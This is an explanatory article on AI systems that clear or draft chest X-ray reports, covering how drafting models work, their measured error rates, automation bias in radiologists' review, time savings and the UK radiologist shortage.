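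The American College of Radiology and RSNA have also objected to autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal studies. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that they thought it wasn't close to safe enough to replace radiologists, partly because no research-based criteria existed to ensure it would work equally well at different hospitals. This matters more if the software repeats its errors, because a weakness that didn't show up at the test hospital could affect many patients elsewhere.

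The opposing argument is that human errors and waiting for a report also harm patients. Software doesn't get tired, and a developer can correct a fault for every hospital. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether slightly less accurate software might be worth using if it relieved an overstretched department. They conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people.

Human error is a weak argument for autonomous reporting, however, because clearing normal X-rays doesn't correct anything that radiologists miss. The Dutch double-reading system does correct misses, and a radiologist still read every image. It found 35 relevant misses among 25,104 X-rays, using less than five hours of an outside radiologist's time and a brief check by the hospitals.

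Delay is a stronger argument, because autonomous reporting can free radiologists to read other X-rays sooner. But the patients who benefit from a shorter queue are mostly not the ones who bear the extra risk, such as a smoker whose nodule the AI misses, and that is a good reason to set a strict limit on extra misses. Allowing no extra misses at all would go too far if the delays harmed more patients than those misses would.

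## How does AI draft a full chest X-ray report, and how good are the drafts?

Software that clears normal X-rays can pass any doubtful study to a radiologist without comment, but a drafting model has to write something about every study, including one that shows a collapsed lung, three tubes and wires from a heart operation. The drafting model will make more mistakes than a cautious clearing system, but a radiologist reads each draft before anyone acts on it. The value of the drafts depends on how often they are wrong and how easily the radiologist can spot the errors.

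### From image to text

Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, developed MAIRA-X, a report-drafting model, using 3.1 million chest X-ray studies. It consists of an image encoder, an adapter and a language model (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025, *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*).

MAIRA-X resizes each X-ray to 518 by 518 pixels and divides it into a grid of 37 by 37 squares. For each of these 1,369 squares, its encoder produces a list of numbers that represents the visual pattern there. The encoder learned to do this from X-rays without their reports.

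The language model also represents words as lists of numbers. The adapter, a small network of four layers, converts the image lists into the same form, so the model can process image squares and text in one sequence. For MAIRA-X, this sequence can include the current frontal and side views, an earlier frontal view, the earlier report and the reason for the request.

The language model then writes the findings one word at a time (strictly, one word or fragment of a word). At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next word, given the images, the other information and the words already written. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps, where the vertical bar means "given":

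P(report) = P(word 1 | images, context) × P(word 2 | word 1, images, context) × …

Training adjusts the adapter and the language model so that the words radiologists wrote become more probable, in this case across about two million studies. It gives every word the same weight, so a dangerous error, such as writing "left" instead of "right", counts the same as a harmless one, such as writing "tiny" instead of "small".

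The extra information lets a drafting model do things that software limited to the current image can't, such as describing how a pneumonia has changed since last week. Huang (2025) describes a model, trained on about 4.2 million X-ray studies of all body parts, that receives clinical information as a structured text prompt. Other models work from a single image.

Older systems check the image for a fixed list of findings, and a template can then supply a sentence for each one. Such a system can't describe anything outside its list, but it also can't refer to an earlier X-ray that doesn't exist. Some newer models combine such a list with a language model. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRead, a research model from the South Korean company Soombit.ai. Its encoder marks suspicious areas and assigns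 them to 61 categories of finding, and its language model writes the report from these results.

### How drafts go wrong

Many of the odder errors come from habits in the reports used to train the models. Radiologists routinely compare an X-ray with the previous one, and 73% of the Mayo studies had an earlier study available. A model trained on such reports may write that something is "unchanged" when it has received only one image. Lingshu, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, made such a comparison in its report on a 35-year-old man with chest discomfort. In another patient's report, MedVersa, a Harvard model, included a statement about communication with a physician, which the image could not have shown.

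Developers can remove some of these habits by cleaning the training text. For MAIRA-X, they used another language model to delete electronic signatures and statements that someone had discussed the results with another radiologist. They also discarded reports that said only "no change". But some problems remained. One radiologist's report in the Mayo collection says that a collapsed lung had improved on a *later* X-ray, which no one could tell from the image.

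Researchers usually call such statements hallucinations. Lim and colleagues use the term only for information that could not come from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison, a patient's history or a measurement. MedVersa also reported a collapsed lung in the 35-year-old, who didn't have one, but this definition makes that a false positive rather than a hallucination. A model can therefore have almost no hallucinations and still report disease that isn't there. AIRead hallucinated in only 0.3% of ratings, yet it reported white patches in the lungs of 65 of the 221 patients whose CT scans showed none.

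Omissions are harder for the radiologist to catch than invented findings, because the draft contains no statement to check against the image. Lingshu left out a large collapsed lung in a 26-year-old man with chest pain, and it missed the other eight collapsed lungs in the same study.

A draft can also put a finding on the wrong side. The patient's right lung appears on the left of the image, and the sentences for the two sides differ only in the word "left" or "right". On the grading scale Lim and colleagues used, this is a major factual error that can make a report unsafe. They counted it together with other errors, so their results don't show how often it happens.

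The error most relevant to clearing X-rays is a fluent normal report on an abnormal study. Normal sentences are very common in the training data. About 300,000 of the Mayo reports had four words or fewer. The developers found that these were normal reports and replaced each one with the same text: "The lungs are clear. Normal cardiomediastinal silhouette. No pneumothorax or pleural effusion." The model is therefore likely to continue "The lungs are" with "clear" even before it takes the image into account.

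Suppose the encoder picks up a faint trace of the nodule behind the 66-year-old smoker's heart. The language model might then give "clear" a probability of 60% and split the other 40% among words that would lead to a description of the nodule. If the software always picks the most probable word, as it did in the study by Lim and colleagues, it writes that the lungs are clear. It writes the same for the 34-year-old woman, although "clear" had a probability of 99.9% in her case. The radiologist cannot tell from the text that "clear" was much less probable for the smoker.

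Good prose makes this problem worse. Radiologists in the same study rated the language as good or excellent in 88% of Lingshu's reports and 78% of radiologists' reports, but Lingshu's reports had by far the most serious misses.

### Would a radiologist accept the draft?

Developers often score drafts by how closely the wording matches a radiologist's report, but the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* warns that the common scores miss clinically dangerous errors. Studies in which radiologists grade the drafts are more informative.

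One of the largest studies, by Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues, appeared in *Radiology* in September 2025. It tested KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model, on X-rays from 1,539 people. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), the X-rays came from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public set of outpatient images. Seven thoracic radiologists judged whether each report was acceptable. The comparison with radiologists' reports excluded the intensive care X-rays.

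According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, the readers accepted 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports as written or with minor changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they allowed no changes, the figures were 66.8% and 75.7%. Most readers also said the AI reports were not yet reliable enough to replace a radiologist's.

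Other studies show a similar gap under a strict standard. For MAIRA-X, 79.4% of the AI reports needed no correction, compared with 84.5% of the original reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a study in which readers accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports, based on 8,580 ratings of each kind. By these measures, the better models come fairly close to everyday human reports, which are often imperfect too.

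KARA-CXR missed fewer abnormalities than the radiologists but raised more false alarms, a difference that acceptability ratings don't show. It detected 81.2% of the X-rays with abnormalities that needed referral, while the radiologists' reports mentioned them in 59.4%. Its specificity was lower, at 81.0% against 93.6%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the AI would find about 81 and the radiologists 59, but the AI would also raise about 171 false alarms and the radiologists 58.

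False alarms do little harm in a system that only clears normal studies, but in a draft, each one describes a disease the patient doesn't have. The radiologist has to spend effort rejecting these findings, and some may remain in the signed report. Still, the extra 22 true findings are a benefit, and probably the best argument for giving radiologists drafts from a sensitive model.

### Serious errors in MAIRA-X drafts

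The MAIRA-X study gives the most detailed account of errors. Sharma and colleagues chose 600 X-rays, half to resemble the patient mix in the intended hospital setting and half to include more tubes and catheters. From a group of nine reviewers, two senior radiologists and one trainee reviewed both reports for each X-ray without knowing which was AI-generated.

| Share of reports with | AI drafts | Original reports |
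|---|---|---|
| A critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Any error | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| A missing finding | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| An error in an existing sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |

The paper calls the rates of critical errors "comparable", but it also reports that the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.0057). MAIRA-X's sentences were nearly as accurate as the radiologists', but it left out more findings, which accounts for most of the gap in overall quality.

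The readers often disagreed. More than 80% of the errors were flagged by only one of the three reviewers, so some may have been matters of preference. The three most senior radiologists therefore re-examined every report that anyone had marked as having a critical error, and decided by majority. The critical error rates fell to 3.1% for the AI reports and 1.2% for the originals, but the AI's rate went from about one and a half times the human rate to about two and a half times. With 600 X-rays, these rates amount to only about 19 AI reports and seven originals, so the ratio is uncertain.

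The researchers also tested MAIRA-X on patients from Mayo, the source of its training reports, and all of them worked for Microsoft or Mayo. The model still had trouble recognising misplaced tubes and catheters, which doctors often want to rule out. Only 8.4% of the tubes and catheters in its training data were misplaced.

### Differences between models

Draft quality varies so much between models that an average for "AI reports" would mean little. Lim and colleagues compared five models on 478 patients who came to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with fever or breathing problems and had a CT scan the same day. Three thoracic radiologists graded six reports for each X-ray, one from each model and one from a radiologist, without being told the source of each.

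In the table, "acceptable" includes reports that needed minor changes, and a "serious miss" is a clinically significant disagreement that the reader considered unacceptable. The last two columns use CT as the reference standard.

| Report by | Median words | Acceptable | Serious miss | Hallucination | Nodules or masses found (of 112) | Collapsed lungs found (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 74.3% | 13.9% | 0.1% | 23 | 7 |
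| AIRead | 10 | 84.5% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 41 | 7 |
| MedGemma (Google) | 275 | 71.4% | 16.8% | 5.4% | 30 | 2 |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 19 | 65.6% | 24.5% | 17.4% | 8 | 5 |
| MedVersa | 46 | 63.7% | 25.9% | 12.3% | 4 | 4 |
| Lingshu | 32 | 41.1% | 43.0% | 11.0% | 1 | 0 |

AIRead did better than the radiologists on most of these measures, but there are several reasons to be cautious about the result. Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, employed at least one of the researchers. AIRead's training data came largely from Korean hospitals, where reports are short, and the readers may have preferred that style. They could probably also recognise some of the models by the length of their reports, since some were 275 words long and others only five.

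The human reports also fell short of radiologists' best work, because trainees wrote about three-quarters of them and specialists wrote the rest during a national doctors' strike that increased their workload. However, some of the radiologists may have seen the CT scan before they finished the report, which would have helped them. The three readers hardly agreed on which AIRead reports contained a serious miss (kappa 0.07, where 0 is chance), partly because they found so few.

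All the reports score worse when CT is the reference standard. By that standard, AIRead detected more nodules and masses than the radiologists but also gave more false positives. It made 41 correct reports of a nodule or mass and 46 in patients who had none, while the radiologists made 23 correct reports and 11 false ones.

The comparison put MAIRA-2, the forerunner of MAIRA-X, at a disadvantage. MAIRA-2 can use earlier images and reports, but Lim and colleagues left those inputs blank so that every model worked from the same single image. Some of its hallucinations may therefore be comparisons with earlier studies that it could have made in ordinary use. The test is still useful for showing what happens when information is missing, as it would be if a hospital's link to its archive failed.

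Other comparisons have found similar or wider gaps. Eun Kyoung Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, tested four models. Depending on the model, 28% to 67% of reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. She expects developers to solve hallucinations soon. In *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, the company Harrison.ai cites a 2026 study of 212 chest X-rays in which radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of reports from the company's own model and 16% to 57% of those from its competitors.

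Models that specialise in radiology tend to do best, but they may still do poorly at a new hospital. Sharma and colleagues found that MAIRA-2 did not transfer well to Mayo's X-rays, although it was trained on several public collections. A hospital choosing a drafting model would need to test that exact version on its own patients, and could infer little about one product from another's good results.

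### Are drafts most reliable on normal studies?

AI drafts are probably better for normal X-rays than for abnormal ones. In a test by MedVersa's developers, its text was at least as good as the human report in 95% of normal studies, but in only 71% of studies overall. Normal X-rays are easier for people to report too. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (2023), six emergency doctors rated reports on 500 X-rays, two-thirds of them normal. Across reports by AI, hospital radiologists and remote radiologists, the average rating was 3.23 for X-rays without a finding and 2.98 for those with one.

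The Seoul results fit the same pattern if age is a rough guide to how much there is to describe. Readers accepted 74% of MAIRA-2's reports on patients under 65 and 59% of those on older patients. They accepted 80% and 70% of the radiologists' reports. AIRead was the exception, with about 85% accepted in both groups, although its reports on older patients needed more small corrections.

A drafting model's high score on normal studies doesn't show that it could issue normal reports alone, because the score doesn't measure how often the patient is healthy when the model writes a normal report. A program that wrote "The lungs are clear" for everyone would be right on every normal study but couldn't distinguish normal studies from abnormal ones.

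Lingshu comes close to this. Its reports mentioned no white patches in the lungs for 197 of the 221 Seoul patients without them, a specificity of 89%, but also for 215 of the 257 patients who had them. Of the 412 patients whose reports either ruled out patches or didn't comment on them, 215 (52%) had them on CT, compared with 57 of 213 (27%) for AIRead. These patients were much sicker than people in a primary care clinic, and some of the patches were visible only on CT, so the rates would be lower elsewhere.

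In the invented hospital with 300 abnormal and 700 normal studies, KARA-CXR's sensitivity of 81.2% and specificity of 81.0% would give 623 reports without a significant abnormality, about 56 of them wrong. That is a miss rate of 9% per cleared study, compared with 1.1% for the invented clearing system at its 0.10 threshold. By the same measure, the radiologists' reports would have left out 122 abnormalities, some of them perhaps on purpose. But if the hospital let KARA-CXR issue its normal reports, no radiologist would have a chance to catch the 56 misses.

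### What a drafting model would need before it could clear studies

The main thing a drafting model lacks is an operating threshold. When it writes the most probable words, it roughly reports whatever seems more likely than not, whereas a system that clears normal studies needs near certainty. Developers would have to extract a score from the model and show that the score separates healthy from ill patients at very high sensitivity.

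A hybrid like AIRead might supply such a score from the part that detects abnormalities. The probability that the model assigns to the normal text is less reliable, because the model spreads probability over many ways of saying the same thing. "The lungs are clear" may have a low probability because "No focal consolidation" was also likely, not because the model detected any sign of disease.

Someone would also have to decide which drafts count as normal. For example, a draft might mention only a healed rib fracture. They would also have to check any software that sorts the drafts automatically.

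Information beyond the image, such as the request and earlier reports, needs separate testing because it could make drafts less accurate as well as more accurate. A model may be more likely to report an X-ray as normal if the previous report was normal or the request was for a "routine check". Researchers could test this by giving the model the same abnormal X-ray with different requests and earlier reports, and counting how often the draft changes from abnormal to normal.

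After that, like any other autonomous system, the model would need a silent trial with enough cleared studies to measure rare serious misses. The radiologists in the trial would have to report each X-ray without seeing the draft, so a hospital that already uses the drafts couldn't rely on its signed reports as the reference standard.

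## Does a radiologist's review correct the draft, and does it save time?

The signature on an AI-drafted report is meant to protect the patient. It shows that a radiologist approved the text, but not how carefully they looked at the image or how many of the draft's mistakes remain. Hospitals should therefore test sign-off as they would any other safety measure, by measuring how often radiologists correct errors before signing.

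### How many errors must the radiologist catch?

Suppose that 5 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error, and that radiologists who write their own reports make a serious error in 3 of every 100. If radiologists signed every draft unread, the hospital would issue 5 faulty reports per 100 instead of 3. To match the reports they write themselves, they have to catch 2 of the 5 errors, or 40%. If they catch fewer, patients get worse reports than if radiologists had written them.

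Radiologists can also add errors, for instance by deleting a finding that was correct. Let *d* be the share of drafts with a serious error, *u* the share of unaided reports with one, *c* the share of draft errors that radiologists catch, and *a* the share of reports to which they add a new one. Signed drafts are then as good as unaided reports when

*d* × (1 − *c*) + *a* = *u*

Solving for the catch rate gives *c* = 1 − (*u* − *a*)/*d*. With no added errors, this is 1 − 3/5, or 40%. If radiologists add a serious error to one report in 100, they have to catch 60%.

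The table applies the formula to the critical error rates that Sharma and colleagues found in MAIRA-X drafts and in the original reports, before and after three senior radiologists re-examined the errors.

| | Drafts with a serious error | Unaided reports with a serious error | Catch rate needed | Catch rate needed if radiologists add errors to 0.5% of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 3% | 40% | 50% |
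| MAIRA-X, all reviewers | 4.6% | 3.0% | 35% | 46% |
| MAIRA-X, after re-examination | 3.1% | 1.2% | 61% | 77% |

Re-examination lowered the measured error rate of the drafts, but it lowered that of the human reports by more. A radiologist would therefore have to catch a larger share of the draft errors for the signed drafts to match the human reports. That share depends on how the two error rates compare.

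Catching 40% of the draft's errors may be hard even for a radiologist who gets 97 reports in 100 right without help, because many of those errors will be on images that people also find difficult, such as the smoker's X-ray with the nodule behind the heart. The radiologist also reads that image with a normal report already on the screen.

### Why a wrong draft is hard to overrule

Automation bias can lead a radiologist to accept a false finding or to stop looking when the draft reports no findings. The clearest measurements of this bias come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions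 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, experience weakened the effect but did not remove it. If chest X-ray drafts had the same effect, very experienced radiologists would be just above the 40% mark in the invented example, and inexperienced ones would be far below it.

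The figures may not apply to draft reports, because the task was different and the suggestions were wrong far more often than good drafts contain serious errors. Radiologists might check better or worse when errors are rarer, but a long run of correct drafts gives them little reason to keep checking.

A more recent mammography experiment is closer to the case of a draft that omits a nodule. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI had wrongly found nothing in 14 of the 60 test mammograms. In such cases, radiologists without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those with it.

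Wrong advice misleads readers even when it comes from people, which weakens the comparison that supporters of drafting often make to checking a trainee's report. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made readers significantly less accurate, whatever the label.

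The order of reading also matters because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A radiologist who reads the draft first already has an answer when they look at the image. Looking at the image first gives them an independent impression to compare with the draft, though they may still give up that impression after reading the draft.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment in which researchers moved 30% of the AI's breast ratings up or down by one category without telling the radiologists. When the advice came before the radiologists' own decision, the researchers counted how often they wrongly followed it. When the advice came afterwards, the researchers counted how often the radiologists abandoned a correct first impression. Looking at the image first therefore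 offers at most some protection.

### Two studies of drafts in real hospitals

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a trial at three Chinese hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists, with one to three years of experience, to work with or without drafts. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before release.

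| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per report | 147.6 s | 120.6 s |
| Average time, three or more findings | 197.6 s | 165.1 s |
| Report quality (out of 5) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Patients reported as having pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

The juniors were 18% faster and their reports scored somewhat higher. The scores also varied less, which suggests that the drafts mainly prevented poor reports. However, each group had only ten radiologists, so a few fast or skilled ones could account for part of the difference. None of the patients had earlier X-rays to compare, which made the work simpler than usual.

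With drafts, the juniors diagnosed pneumonia in about 48 more patients. The researchers think the drafts gave them the confidence to turn vague observations into firm diagnoses. That helps if the patients had pneumonia, but the number would also rise if the juniors were accepting false findings. The reference standard may not distinguish between the two, because it was the seniors' signed reports, and the seniors had probably seen the AI-assisted versions.

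In the trial, a senior radiologist still checked everything, which is a different safeguard from the one most hospitals would use. The researchers did not measure whether this check became faster. They estimate that a radiologist who reads 200 chest X-rays a day would save 90 minutes, but only on the junior's part of the work.

Northwestern University's 12-hospital system in Illinois used drafts on a larger scale and without an extra check. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using drafts between November 2023 and April 2024 to an equal number they had reported earlier, without drafts. About 82% were chest X-rays. The average reporting time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5%, while a control group without drafts showed no change.

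The paper reports a total saving of more than 63 hours, which is about 19 seconds per X-ray. Its averages suggest a larger saving of 29 seconds, perhaps because the statistical model gives more weight to radiologists who read few studies. The radiologists could choose whether to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more often for simple cases. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a later Northwestern study of 52,230 CT scans, which also used earlier reports by the same radiologists for comparison.

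Northwestern's radiologists made 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for a typical chest X-ray, although some of these were probably stylistic. Other radiologists then reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Corrections after signing were similarly rare, with 16 before the radiologists had drafts and 17 with them.

This is reassuring only about large effects. The review included 200 chest X-ray reports of each kind, and a study would need about 1,500 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 3% to 5%. Later corrections include only the errors that somebody noticed. If a radiologist overlooks a nodule and signs a draft reporting a normal X-ray, the report may go uncorrected until the patient returns with symptoms.

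Neither study measured the catch rate, which requires drafts with known errors. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to simulate AI drafts, with one to three deliberate errors in half the cases. Three radiologists edited these drafts and also reported from a standard template for comparison. Three readers are too few to establish a catch rate for the profession, but larger studies could copy the method.

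### Where the saved time comes from

A draft can save time on writing, on looking at the image, or both. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, used an eye tracker to measure the two separately. Eight readers at a German hospital each reported on 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways: typing free text, filling in a template, and correcting a template that AI had filled in. Four were novices, including two medical students, and four were trainee radiologists with about three and a half years of experience.

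| | Free text | Empty template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Eyes on the image, novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Eyes on the image, more experienced readers | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The template saved 51 seconds without any AI, and the AI saved another 12. A hospital that replaces dictation with AI drafts could therefore credit the AI with time that a good template would have saved on its own.

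The more experienced readers looked at the image for about as long with AI as without it. With AI, novices spent less than a third as long looking at the image as they did with free text, although the drop between the empty template and the AI version was not statistically significant. With both templates, readers looked more at the regions the template covered and less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. The template had no entry for a collapsed lung.

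Accuracy still improved with AI, but the AI alone scored 0.81, higher than the readers did with its help, so their changes introduced more errors than they fixed. Khoobi and colleagues had told the readers that the AI was a work in progress, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it. The result covers only the findings on the template, and the AI was trained on X-rays from the same hospital. Every reader also did the AI session last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

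In a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the saving was on X-rays where the AI found nothing, which are also where a nodule it missed would be. The reading time for these fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds, while X-rays with findings took as long as before.

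The main difficulty with drafts is that radiologists can also save time by looking at the image less carefully. Suppose looking at the image takes 60 seconds and writing the report takes 40. A perfect draft could save up to 40% of the time without any loss of care. If a hospital measured a saving of 60%, at least 20 seconds must have come from looking. Signing without looking at the image would be fastest, but it would catch no errors.

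Radiologists may read faster because a good draft directs their attention to the right place or because they are less careful, and a study that reports only reading time can't distinguish the two. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI reports. Their reading times fell, and over time they accepted more reports without changes. The researchers interpreted this as growing confidence, which is good only if the accepted reports were correct.

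### When the saving does not appear

Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that AI tools which only mark suspicious areas can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which marks are false. He argues that a draft saves time because radiologists don't have to write the report from scratch.

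Vestre Viken, the Norwegian hospital trust that later piloted ChestLink, expected its radiologists to read faster with BoneView, which draws boxes around suspected fractures. They did not, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves clinical workflows in European hospital system*. In the trust's preliminary tests, AI help had raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 93% to 98%.

The time savings went to emergency doctors and patients rather than radiologists. Radiographers sent 8,500 of 35,000 patients home directly after a negative AI result, and emergency doctors had 6,000 fewer consultations. The trust estimates that patients waited 250 days less in total, which would be about 42 minutes for each patient sent home. BoneView does not write reports, so these figures don't predict how much time a drafting system would save. But because the time saved may not be the radiologists', a hospital should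 measure the saving before it reduces their hours.

### Findings the radiologist would have missed

The best reply to these worries is that unaided radiologists also miss findings, and a draft may mention what they would have overlooked. The break-even formula already accounts for this benefit. If the draft is right about an image that the radiologist would have misread, and the radiologist leaves the draft unchanged, the signed report has no error.

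There is some evidence that AI reports help radiologists read X-rays faster and miss fewer abnormalities. In a study summarised in the same review as the 18,680 X-rays, AI reports cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised radiologists' sensitivity for a widened mediastinum from 84.3% to 90.8%. Sensitivity also rose for several other findings. One of the researchers worked for the model's developer.

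In a silent trial, hospitals used draft text from Northwestern's model to look for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention, and identified 24 of 33. One patient had gone home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. An immediate draft could have prevented that. In the other nine cases, the draft stated that there was no significant collapsed lung, although the radiologist reported one. Eight of these nine were small or uncertain, and a confident draft is most likely to sway a radiologist in such cases.

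Drafts therefore help most when radiologists accept the correct ones and overrule the wrong ones. Radiologists who trust or distrust drafts in general do only one of these. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes research in which AI made readers faster and more confident but not more accurate. The researchers were particularly concerned about automation bias.

### Keeping the review independent

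The software could hide the draft until the radiologist has looked at the image and recorded a short verdict. For the 34-year-old woman, the radiologist might click "normal", see a matching draft, and sign it. If only the radiologist or only the draft reports the smoker's nodule, the software can flag the conflict. The extra step adds a few seconds to every study and doesn't help when both miss the nodule, but it leaves a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the draft. The AuntMinnieEurope experiment suggests that the software should also prompt for a reason when a radiologist changes the first verdict to match the AI.

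Another option is to link each sentence to the part of the image it describes, as MAIRA-2 can. The radiologist can then quickly check whether a reported nodule is really a nipple shadow, or whether the fluid is on the left or the right. Links are much less useful for catching findings the draft omits. The sentence "The lungs are clear" refers to both lungs, so a link would not direct the radiologist to the space behind the heart.

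The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. They reduced both kinds of bias in the experiment with altered breast ratings. In an earlier experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with a deliberately biased AI and 63.9% when the AI also explained its results, a difference that could be due to chance. Good rationales from language models led readers in a chest imaging study to accept correct advice but could also make them rely too much on incorrect suggestions, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. The researchers thought expertise might protect against such overreliance.

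The AI could also help while the radiologist writes the report, instead of drafting all of it first. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* explores ways to do this. This approach should make it harder to sign a report without thinking, but it probably saves less writing than a complete draft.

A hospital could measure the catch rate directly by planting errors in drafts. If it planted a serious error in one draft in 100, it would have planted 200 after 20,000 drafts. If radiologists caught 120 of them, the catch rate would be 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. The planted errors would have to include omissions as well as false findings. The hospital would also need to have radiologists read a random sample of studies without a draft, because the break-even point depends on how often they make errors unaided.

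Planting errors in live reports is risky, so the software would have to stop any report that still contained a planted error after signing and tell the radiologist at once. It should also restore the original draft for a fresh review, because that draft may contain errors of its own.

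## Does the shortage of radiologists justify autonomous reporting?

Supporters of autonomous reporting often begin with staffing. Nash and colleagues, for example, present it as a possible answer to Britain's shortage of radiologists and its backlog of unreported X-rays. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. There are too few radiologists.
2. Chest X-rays therefore wait too long for a report, or never get one.
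3. The delay harms patients.
4. Software that reports normal X-rays alone would free enough of radiologists' time to matter.
5. No safer remedy is available soon.

The argument depends on all five. Even a hospital with a severe shortage would have no reason to accept more missed abnormalities if the software saved very little time, or if a safer option worked equally well.

### How short of radiologists is Britain?

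The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which had replies from every UK radiology department, puts the shortfall of consultants at 32%. The UK has 2,313 fewer full-time consultants than the roughly 7,200 the college considers necessary for safe and effective care.

The college represents radiologists and chooses the standard for measuring the shortage, so an outside comparison is useful. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, counting trainees, and the European Union has 12.7. The UK has a shortage by either standard, but its size differs. Reaching the EU average would take 23% more radiologists, while filling the college's shortfall would take nearly 50% more consultants.

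Nash and colleagues give older figures, a 30% shortfall that could reach 40% by 2028. They cite the Royal College of Radiologists' 2015 census, but the figures match its 2023 census, which AuntMinnieEurope's *Wake-up call sounded on U.K. radiology workforce crisis* summarises as a shortage of 1,962 radiologists, rising to 3,670 by 2028. Katharine Halliday, then the college's president, used the same percentages when she called on the UK to "urgently embrace" AI. The college's *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census* then forecast a 39% shortfall by 2029, and the latest edition forecasts 40% by 2030. The forecast date has moved from 2028 to 2030 over two editions, but the college has also refined its method, so the editions aren't strictly comparable.

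Complex scans such as CT and MRI, not chest X-rays, drive the college's forecast. The number of consultants grew by 3.9% a year from 2020 to 2025, while the number of complex scans grew by 5.9% a year. Autonomous reporting of chest X-rays would ease the shortage only if radiologists spent the time they saved on complex scans.

Good figures for other countries are harder to find. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) notes that the number of radiologists in the United States has grown since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would soon replace them. The United States could still have a shortage, as Britain does even though its workforce is also growing. For poorer countries, Oxipit cites a World Health Organization estimate that two-thirds of the world's people have no access to diagnostic imaging. This estimate counts people who can't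 get imaging at all, so it doesn't show how many images have no radiologist to read them.

### How long do chest X-rays wait?

Nash and colleagues also write that an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. The figure probably comes from an old survey by the college, described in COVER's *Patients facing X-ray waits*. A quarter of English radiology departments said they had a total of 81,137 X-rays that had waited that long. Multiplying by four gives about 325,000, which the college rounded to 300,000. Some departments had no delays and others had serious ones, so the national estimate depends heavily on which departments replied.

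The survey counted X-rays in general, but the number has since been cited as a count of chest X-rays. Dinerstein's *I'm Reading As Fast As I Can* quotes a comment about 330,000 "X-rays" under a summary that gives the figure as over 300,000 "chest X-rays".

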